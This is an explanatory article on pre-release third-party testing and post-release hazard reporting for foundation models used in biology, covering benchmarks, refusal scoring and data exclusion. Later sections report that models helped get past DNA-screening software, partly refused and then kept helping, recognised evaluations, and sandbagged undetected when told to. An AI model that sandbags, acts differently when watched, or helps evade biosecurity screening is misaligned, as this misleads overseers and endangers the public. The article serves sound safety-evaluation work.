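# Third-party testing before release and hazard reporting after release for foundation models used in science

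## What is being proposed, and for which models?

Third-party testing before release and hazard reporting after release are two proposed ways of limiting the danger from foundation models that scientists use. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. In third-party testing, an organization independent of the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. In hazard reporting, anyone who finds a danger in a released model can report it to people able to act on it. Both proposals respond to the risk that some of the abilities that make a model useful in a laboratory could also help someone cause mass harm. Biology has had the most attention because an infectious disease can spread far beyond where it starts.

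### The models

Scientists use two kinds of model. General-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, work in ordinary language. A student whose protein keeps coming out of purification in pieces can describe what she did, paste in her measurements and get a list of likely causes and a plan for the next attempt. The think tank CNAS (2024) singled out this kind of troubleshooting as a concern because it speeds up the cycle of designing, building and testing that any working biological agent depends on.

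Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as DNA, protein sequences, protein structures and sometimes images, rather than from text. Evo 2 learned from genomes, and a geneticist can use it to estimate whether a patient's genetic variant is likely to damage a gene. ESM3 generates new proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules. These three are broad models, but many biological AI models do only one job. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, point out that developers of such narrow models know a model's purpose before they build it, whereas worrying abilities in general-purpose models tend to emerge unintentionally.

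Chemical models predict the properties of molecules or propose new ones. The US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main testing body for AI, treated chemical and biological models as a single class when it asked for public comment in October 2024.

The two main kinds of model are also becoming harder to separate. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, remember and operate other software, which may include biological AI models. Many of these biological models take expertise to run, because the user has to pick the right one, prepare the input, often write code, and interpret output that is not in any human language. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body of the leading developers, describes how an agent could take over much of that work. It cites recent evaluations in which agents managed the first steps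 of choosing and operating such tools.

The brief distinguishes two possible effects of an agent. The agent may let less skilled people use capabilities that already exist, and it may let experts do things that nobody could do before. An evaluator who tests only the agent or only the biological model can therefore miss what the two can do together.

### Dual use, and what a model cannot supply

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves beneficial research but could also help cause serious harm. A clear example is predicting immune escape, which happens when a virus mutates in a way that gets it past the immunity people have from vaccines or earlier infections. Researchers built a model called EVEscape to predict which mutations do this. Vaccine designers can use its predictions to prepare for variants that have not yet spread, but the same predictions would interest someone who wanted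 to make existing vaccines less effective. Developers can't remove this risk by fixing the model's faults, because it comes from the predictions the model was built to make.

But to do physical harm with a model's prediction, a person would also need materials, equipment, time and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that comes from laboratory work and is hard to convey in writing. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of testing, make this point in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said there was a false impression that AI had made producing biological weapons easy, when it is "very complex, very complicated". Anita Cicero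 of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered in the same article that people should listen to what developers expect of the next generation of models.

Both positions have some support. Hanke and colleagues describe a recent set of experiments in which proteins redesigned with AI did not work well enough in laboratory tests. But Pannu and colleagues list developments that reduce the need for hands-on skill, including automated laboratories that customers rent over the internet and language models that can direct laboratory robots. A model supplies one part of what is needed, so its importance depends on how hard the other parts remain to get.

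### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, outsiders test it, but the developer recruits or directs them, or they have a business stake in the result, as a large customer would. In third-party testing, an organization independent of the developer tests it.

Developers already test their own models, and nobody knows those models better, but internal testing has a credibility problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as independent. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment says that third parties can confirm a developer's safety claims, apply a separate method to the same question, or add expertise that the developer lacks. Brundage (2026) observes that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts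 or food supply chains.

In practice, these categories are not always kept separate. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described several arrangements as third-party evaluation, including the company's partnerships with government AI safety institutes and its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts whom OpenAI itself enlists to probe its models. Under the definitions above, the network is closer to second-party testing.

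### The 2024 proposal

The best-known call for mandatory testing of biological AI models appeared in *Science* in August 2024. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues asked governments to require an independent evaluation of the most advanced biological models before release. Developers who signed a voluntary statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign had already promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and to run them before releasing a model. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed this but thought it inadequate, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers usually lack expertise in biosecurity, and there was no standard way to assess the risk. They added that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary ethics to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus contained.

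Bloomfield and colleagues meant the requirement to be narrow. It would cover models trained with very large computing resources (their example was more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations) on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. It would also cover smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data connecting the genes of viruses to traits that matter for pandemic spread. This second criterion is arguably more important, because a modest model trained on such data could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on ordinary data. All other models would be exempt, because Bloomfield and colleagues thought that trying to control a vast swath of AI research would do more harm than good.

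A US federal agency would be able to order an evaluation of any covered model and, if necessary, impose safety measures. The agency would start from a presumption of openness, but it could limit who may use the model or require that users reach it only through the developer's servers. These rules would apply to companies and to laboratories with government grants. Evaluators would assess whether the model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent, or better able to evade the immune system and medical treatments.

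Testing directly whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen could be dangerous, since the most convincing proof would require making the pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggested harmless proxies. For example, to learn whether AI-controlled robots could make a dangerous organism, evaluators could test how far the robots get with a benign one. Officials would decide beforehand what result counts as worrying, perhaps based on the percentage of steps that the AI completes without human help. However, a proxy is informative only if performance on the harmless organism resembles performance on the dangerous one, and evaluators have no safe way to check that.

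Bloomfield and colleagues expected the models of 2024 to pass. Their case rested on what might come next, and particularly on the common academic practice of publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it operates. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, had tried to prevent misuse by data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous material out of training. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. Within weeks of the release, other scientists had trained the published model further on viruses that infect humans. The viruses belonged to a benign family and nobody came to harm, but the episode showed that a test of the released version might be a poor guide to the version in circulation a month later.

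The protein designers David Baker and George Church have argued that governments should concentrate on the step where someone turns digital designs into physical molecules, rather than on the models, because the designs are harmless until then. Their main proposal is to have DNA suppliers screen their orders. Bloomfield and colleagues also supported compulsory screening, but replied that no country yet required it by law and that a determined person might evade it even where it was required.

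Hanke and colleagues, who include several of the 2024 group, have since argued that testing a finished model comes late, when changes are expensive and the pressure to publish is greatest. For models with a known purpose, they say, risks and benefits could be reviewed before training begins. They also reported in June 2026 that biological AI models still faced no legally binding requirements to reduce misuse.

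### Which capabilities to look for first

A rule requiring evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities is of little use until someone specifies which ones. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu and colleagues addressed this by starting from a 2024 US government policy on risky laboratory research, which sorts experiments by the outcome they could produce, and asking what the equivalent ability would be in an AI model.

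The policy has two categories. Category 1 covers nine broad outcomes, among them greater toxicity, a wider range of hosts and resistance to treatment. Category 2 concerns pathogens with pandemic potential, and it is here that Pannu and colleagues would have evaluators begin. It contains four capabilities:

- making a pathogen more transmissible among humans
- making it more virulent in humans
- helping it evade human immunity
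- recreating, acquiring or using a pathogen with pandemic potential, including an eradicated one.

The ranking is based on the scale of the possible harm. A toxin, or a pathogen that does not pass from person to person, ranks lower because the damage does not spread by itself, though it may injure large numbers of people. Most chemical risks therefore rank lower too. The ranking reverses ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, smaller accidents.

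Pannu and colleagues also advise against building tests around a list of named pathogens. Modern biotechnology works increasingly with parts of organisms, so a dangerous trait can turn up in something that is on no list, and passing a list-based test may give false reassurance. Lists do make rules easy to follow, and they remain useful for controlling access to physical organisms. How to test for a general capability depends on the type of model. A bank of written questions can work for a general-purpose model, while a biological AI model needs computational tasks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had already urged the AI Safety Institute, in its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), to develop a standard suite of tests for capabilities of concern.

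At the time of writing, Pannu and colleagues counted only one example in their table that scientists had fully achieved and validated, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity. Several others were under active development.

### Why add reporting after release?

The idea of a hazard reporting system comes mostly from people who study how AI systems fail in use, and who borrow from industries where reporting is routine, such as aviation and medicine. Bloomfield and colleagues did not ask for such a system.

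Suppose a university restricts a biological AI model to researchers whose identity it has checked, but the login system still accepts people who have left. That is a *flaw*, a defect that allows something the university's rules forbid. It creates a *hazard*, a circumstance that could lead to harm, whether or not any has happened, because unauthorized people can now use a dual-use capability. If a former member uses the model to design a harmful sequence and orders the DNA, but the supplier's screening stops the order, that is a *near miss*. If a similar order later gets through elsewhere and someone falls ill from the product, that is an *incident*, an event in which the model contributed to harm. A hazard can also exist without a flaw, as when a model works perfectly but has a dangerous capability.

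Sources define "incident", "hazard" and "flaw" differently. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents. It also distinguishes a hazard inside a model from a "situation", in which the hazard has met an environment where it can do damage, such as when a model with dangerous capabilities is publicly deployed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering all the others. These differences matter when a law or form requires people to report "incidents", because near misses may or may not be included.

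The argument for reporting begins with the limits of testing, since an evaluator can test only for uses somebody has thought of, and only on the version of the model that exists at the time. Longpre and colleagues say that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their systems, especially when people use them in settings nobody considered during development. Wei and Heim go further, citing normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures in sufficiently complex systems are inevitable over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that reporting, by contrast, lets regulators learn about new sources of risk without having to list the possible harms in advance.

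Reporting alone would not be enough either, mainly because some models are released with open weights. If a company runs a model on its own servers, a report can lead it to add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't do any of this to their copies or see how they use them. Hanke and colleagues call such models "irrevocably distributed". The test before release is therefore the developer's last chance to withhold an open model.

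The kind of harm involved is another reason not to rely too heavily on reports. Airlines can learn from frequent small mishaps, but learning about pandemic risk from incidents would be too dangerous. A useful reporting system for biology would therefore have to collect hazards and near misses before an incident occurs.

A report about an open model can still do some good, because other people may be able to respond even when the developer cannot. For example, Hanke and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers found that biological AI models could redesign proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software failed to recognise them. The researchers could not recall the models, but they showed that the screening software could be patched.

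## How are general-purpose models tested for dangerous capabilities before release?

To judge whether a general-purpose model could help someone cause biological harm, evaluators have to find out both what the model can do and what it will do for a user it knows nothing about. No single test covers both, so they combine several. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that designs such tests and runs them on unreleased models, had access to two checkpoints (copies saved during development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week of testing from 2 to 9 April 2026.

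Developers safeguard commercial models of this kind by training them to decline certain requests and by running separate filters that scan conversations and block hazardous ones. For this assessment, OpenAI switched off its biological filters but left the trained refusals in place. Evaluators prefer to test with the filters off to learn what someone could get from the model after bypassing them, but the results then don't describe what an ordinary user would encounter after launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report on hacking ability from the UK government's AI Security Institute, comes with the same warning because the institute also tested with safeguards disabled.

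SecureBio gave the models written questions, requests they should refuse, and computing tasks to carry out as agents. Three of its specialists also had long conversations with the models.

### Written questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, some with images. Many questions are about troubleshooting, because SecureBio also wanted to test tacit knowledge. The questions cover dual-use methods but leave out overtly hazardous material. The test therefore measures skills close to the dangerous ones, and an evaluator has to infer from the results whether a model has the dangerous skills themselves.

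The later of the two checkpoints scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and refused no questions. It also beat every expert who had taken the test, which only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done.

A score of 52% is better than it sounds, because on a multiple-response question the model has to select every correct statement, and one mistake loses the whole question. If each question offered five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 88% of the time would get all five right on about 53% of the questions, while someone who managed 74% would score only 22%. Experts score close to the lower figure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers a later model, gives the expert baseline as 21.6%.

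SecureBio used three other sets of questions, with these results for the same checkpoint:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Score | Refused | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
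| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have (96 open questions) | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

SecureBio gives the VCT score a margin of 0.3 points either way. This margin measures how much the score varies between runs on the same questions, and it is small because SecureBio ran the test at least ten times. A new set of 322 similar questions could easily move the score by two or three points.

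### Comparing a model with experts

SecureBio puts these scores in context by giving the same tests to specialists and calculating the percentage of specialists the model outscores. It placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on all four benchmarks, meaning the model outscored every specialist.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because SecureBio often assigns an expert only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.5 beat every expert but one, and that person had answered just two questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, an expert who answers two questions can only score 0, 50 or 100%, so whether they finish above or below the model depends largely on luck. Luck can also favour the model, because an expert who would have done well on the full test may have drawn a few unusually hard questions.

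The comparison may also be unfair to the models, because people who answer only questions from their own field should do better than they would on the whole test. A model that beats them on the whole test has done so across fields that no one person covers. But a novice would not need a model that is better than every virologist, since help at the level of an ordinary competent one might be enough. The percentile therefore measures how far the models surpass the people available for comparison better than it measures danger.

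### What a refusal does to a score

Claude Opus 4 ranks above GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test even though it refused more than 90% of the questions. That ranking depends on refusal-corrected scoring, which excludes refused questions from the score.

Suppose a model is given 200 tasks, refuses 70 and solves 91 of the other 130. Its raw score, which counts refusals as failures, is 91 out of 200, or 45.5%. Its corrected score, which leaves refusals out, is 91 out of 130, or 70%. The model's true ability is 45.5% if it would have failed all the refused tasks, and 161 out of 200, or 80.5%, if it would have solved them all. Its ability could be anywhere in between, and the width of that range, 35 points, equals the share of tasks the model refused.

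The corrected score is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. This is doubtful because models refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the others. GPT-5.5 refused only 0.1% of the questions on the pathogen test, so refusals barely affect its score. For Opus 4, the range of possible scores on the same test covers almost the whole scale, so its first place is very weak evidence of its ability.

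OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes in its own biology tests to get a cautious upper bound, according to a company statement quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In the example above, OpenAI would report 80.5%. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but it makes trends hard to interpret. Some of GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped, and OpenAI attributed most of the jump to the model's safety training, since a model that refuses more gets a higher score.

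### Testing the refusals themselves

SecureBio also has a benchmark for refusals, called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes how 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand and agreed on each over three rounds of checking. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 prompts seek the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to everyone.
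- 149 prompts concern dual-use research, which a model should refuse to the general public but could discuss with researchers whose identity and purpose someone has checked.
- 144 prompts are harmless, though some come close to risky subjects, and a model should always answer them.

The harmless prompts are necessary because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

GPT-5.5 answered harmless prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 did, but refused fewer dangerous ones. SecureBio drew no conclusion from the lower refusal rate, because GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint with them off. Switching off the filters made the test of ability more informative, but it also made the safeguards harder to assess.

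BioTIER has been more useful for comparing models that are already available. SecureBio ran it on 52 models from 10 developers, the oldest from 2022. The models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost all of the prompts they should have refused. A few highly capable closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers, refused the most. Even the best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, so someone refused by a closed model may soon find an open-weight model that is nearly as capable and will answer.

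Models could refuse dangerous requests and still answer most harmless ones. Almost every model answered almost all of the 144 harmless requests, and many answered every one. The lowest rate was 75%, from a model that refused about 36. The models that were best at refusing dangerous requests answered somewhat fewer harmless ones, but the harmless questions they refused were mostly close to dangerous topics and seldom ordinary biology.

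Scientists may still lose more than these figures suggest. BioTIER scores a refusal as correct when an unverified user asks a dual-use research question, and some of those users will be virologists doing legitimate work. Whether refusals hinder their work depends on how easily they can get verified access, which BioTIER does not measure.

The scores also changed while SecureBio was finishing the study. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added filtering, and it handled harmless prompts as well as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse at refusing dangerous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Developers can change a model's safeguards at any time after launch, so pre-release results for safeguards go out of date faster than results for ability. SecureBio's BioTIER does not yet cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed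 to get around a model's refusals, or languages other than English.

### Tasks for agents

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 as an agent, with coding tools and specialist software, because good answers to questions do not prove that a model can complete a task.

One of its two agent benchmarks, ABC-Bench, has three tasks that correspond to steps on a possible route to harm: designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' screening software, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 equalled or beat GPT-5.4 on all three and outperformed the median expert, though it set no records. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes failed because of trivial errors, such as bad indentation in a script. A human user could correct these in seconds, so testing the agent alone may understate what the two could do together.

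ABLE, the other benchmark, has nine tasks that follow a dual-use protein design workflow. The agent writes a plan, then carries out steps such as finding a protein's structure, choosing a design tool and ranking the results. It must operate biological AI models such as AlphaFold 3, so ABLE tests the agent and those models together. SecureBio had expert results for comparison on only three of the nine tasks.

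GPT-5.5 refused so many of the ABLE tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. It stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, which left no runs for calculating a score corrected for refusals. Its raw score on that task was still above zero because, after declining, it would propose a less openly dual-use alternative and work on that in a way that met many of the original task's criteria. On ABC-Bench's screening task, the model also wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

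Counting refusals assumes that a user who gets a refusal gets nothing else. That assumption fails here, so a simple count would overestimate the protection, and the corrected score leaves out assistance that the model gave. The only remedy is to read what the model did after it declined.

### Twenty-two hours of conversation

Three SecureBio specialists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints to find out how much dual-use knowledge the models had and how willing they were to answer risky questions.

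Both checkpoints tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limits the help a novice could get, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level direction. Innocent framing sometimes weakened refusals, and the safer answers occasionally still contained dual-use information. The specialists did not make a concerted attempt to jailbreak the checkpoints, so SecureBio remained uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

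One of the conversations was a better test of scientific reasoning than most benchmark questions. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model is very unlikely to have read it. The model then interpreted two of the study's figures correctly. But in another conversation, it misread a published paper and defended the mistake until the specialist pointed it out.

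Conversation with a model can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a benchmark for, but it produces no score to compare with later models, and the result depends on who is talking to the model. The model refused so many questions from two of the three specialists about their own fields of virology that they could not establish how much it knew. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

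### What later assessments added

The next assessment dealt with the refusal problem more directly. SecureBio tested both the planned launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organizations on 26 June 2026, and a "railfree" variant with neither filters nor trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version refused the DNA screening task outright, so testing it alone would have produced no score. The railfree variant set a new record on the task and, on most attempts, found a known way past one commercial screening system, though SecureBio considered the method inconvenient for a malicious person to use in practice.

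SecureBio also added ReproBAIT, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper describing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered on average 82% of the original tools' performance. Developers who publish a paper but withhold the model's weights may therefore reveal more than they expect.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, which SecureBio says is about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but the April checkpoint scored 53.2%. OpenAI may have changed the model before launch, and the software around a model can also affect its score, so the figures need not conflict. They suggest that a score applies to a particular version in a particular set-up. SecureBio also ran BioTIER after the limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the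 best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a change in the model before launch. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and tested several variants, including a railfree one and some with full safeguards. On a harder version of the screening task, earlier checkpoints with their filters off had refused every request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could carry over to hazardous sequences. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the one without filters refused every request on the task. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

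With full safeguards on, the filters had blocked the task throughout, so ordinary users would not have been exposed. SecureBio was concerned about cases where a jailbreak defeats the filters or OpenAI turns them off for trusted customers. It is also unclear how broadly the repair works. The updated variant passed the benchmark that had revealed the fault, but it might do less well on requests that OpenAI had not seen fail.

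OpenAI's own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra included two new exercises with outsiders. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. In one exercise, the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out without help, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. The project would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. In the other exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science used a railfree variant of the model to look for ideas about new biological threats. They found that the variant had trouble combining known concepts into anything novel.

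Their finding is relevant to OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological risk as "High". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) associates that level with help for a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and the "Critical" level with help for an expert pursuing a new one. However, the two experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialized knowledge. An adversary with the expertise described in the Critical level would ask better questions.

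### Worn-out benchmarks and leaked questions

Critics of benchmarks object that models have become too capable for them. On the VCT, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, nearly three times the expert baseline. A score of 61% leaves enough room for the test to distinguish between models, but comparing models with people provides no further information once they outscore every expert. A low score used to be reassuring because a model that couldn't answer the questions was unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but a high score does not establish that a model would help, since laboratory work may depend on things the questions leave out.

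SecureBio has responded with harder tests and a combined measure, the Bio Capabilities Index, which merges a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the index over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse more often and refusals lower the score. The index is more useful for following this trend than for judging one model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, improved on virology and pathogens but got worse on molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge, which an average would hide. A reader of SecureBio's article asked how anyone could show that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Answering that question requires laboratory trials.

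Another objection is that a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. The clearest example is in cyber security, where OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one from the historical record and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, so the improvement between the models was real even though leakage had made the original score unreliable.

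Biologists can't rely on a stream of newly disclosed flaws for unseen test questions, so they need other sources. Turner describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026. The model has to estimate how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. It can't have memorized the answers because they aren't public. However, 21 results are too few for a precise score, and the set loses its value as soon as the academics publish.

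SecureBio has also produced a second version of the VCT that is more resistant to shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from a question's wording. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is good evidence that shortcuts were not responsible for its result. It is weaker evidence against leakage, which can inflate a score even when the questions are carefully worded.

### Models that show signs of recognizing a test

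All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. That assumption has become less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, was that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes, or appears to recognize, that it is being tested.

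Researchers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, did this with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the figures. At a very high setting for reasoning effort, the model expressed awareness of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour in its tests, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way about how the model would behave elsewhere, because the model expressed awareness so often and testing lasted only three days.

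Apollo tested for deception and sabotage, so its figures do not apply directly to biology. A model can easily recognize a set of 322 virology questions as an exam, but this distorts the results only if it changes the model's behavior. In a test of refusals, the model might be more careful than it would be with a real user, making its safeguards look better than they are. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

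There is evidence that current models can sandbag. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, it did so without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging. Those experiments do not show that the model has ever held back in a biology test without being told to. Mowshowitz is nevertheless worried about that possibility, because GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level. The drop could have a more ordinary cause. Under OpenAI's scoring rule, for instance, a model that refuses less often can get a lower score with no change in ability.

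One partial remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. The LessWrong review reports that in simulations based on real tasks, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far below the rates Apollo found, though GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2.8%. Another partial remedy is to discount the affected results. OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons openly about how someone will grade or monitor it, evaluators can treat the test much like one whose questions have leaked.

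Both remedies depend on the model stating its awareness. Apollo Research warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. A railfree variant removes the refusals that hide ability, but it could still underperform.

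## How are specialised biological and chemical models tested?

Evaluators find out what most biological AI models have learned by comparing their output with natural sequences or laboratory measurements, because these models do not work in ordinary language and cannot answer written questions. Evo 2, for example, takes a stretch of DNA and either continues it or calculates how probable it is. ESM3 takes in and returns descriptions of proteins.

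These models also have no trained refusals to test. The main safeguard for an open biological model is data exclusion, which is meant to keep the model from gaining dangerous abilities, so testing what the model can do also tests the safeguard. Evaluators can, however, set tasks in words for agents that operate biological models, as SecureBio does with ABLE.

### Perplexity, rank correlation and probes

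Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a sequence one letter at a time. Suppose an evaluator gives a model some DNA from baker's yeast and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to the correct letter at each of *N* positions. The perplexity is:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

DNA has four letters, so a model that assigns each letter a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A model that always assigns the correct letter a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Low perplexity means the model has learned the patterns in the kind of DNA it was tested on, but not necessarily what the DNA does.

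Rank correlation comes closer to measuring a useful ability. Biologists can make thousands of versions of a protein, each with a different mutation, and measure how well each version works. An evaluator can then check how closely the model's ranking of the mutations matches the laboratory ranking. For example, a laboratory might rank five mutants of the jellyfish protein that glows green from brightest to dimmest, and a model might place the middle one correctly but swap the first two and the last two. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of mutants and *d* is the difference between a mutant's two ranks. Four mutants are one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

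Both of these measures use the model's output, but a model may contain information that its output does not reveal. Before producing an answer, the model converts the input into lists of numbers called internal representations. A probe is a small, separate predictor trained on labelled examples to predict a property of the input from these numbers.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues did something similar in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the paper that introduced the model. They studied BRCA1, a human gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast cancer, and trained a small classifier on Evo 2's representations to separate mutations that disable the gene from those that do not. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, so given one mutation of each kind, it would rank the disabling one higher 95% of the time. Evo 2's ordinary output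 scored about 0.90 on the full set of BRCA1 mutations. However, the score of a probe like this depends partly on what it learned from its examples, so a careful evaluator also runs the same probe on a model that should contain no information about the subject.

### What the developers of Evo 2 did

Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. As with the first Evo, its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and before releasing the model in February 2025, they tested whether the exclusion had worked. Perplexity was higher on viruses from the US government's list of dangerous agents than on harmless viruses or bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The developers also compared the model's output with laboratory measurements of mutations in proteins from human viruses and found no correlation. Finally, they gave the model part of a viral protein and asked it to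 generate the rest, but the results resembled the real protein no more than random sequences would.

Brixi and colleagues concluded that the exclusion had "the intended outcomes", but warned that further training for a specific task might get around it. They then released the model's weights, code and training data.

The generation test also had a significant gap, given that the model's purpose is to design new sequences. It measured how much of the natural protein the model recovered, so a new sequence that worked but looked quite different would have counted as a failure.

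Four of the paper's authors, all at Stanford, did the safety work. Three of them, including Pannu, had co-written the 2024 proposal in *Science* that criticized the first Evo and called for mandatory testing. Involving these critics made the assessment more credible than a purely internal one, but it was closer to second-party than third-party testing, because the people who judged the model's safety also co-wrote the paper announcing it.

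### ESM3 and other protein models

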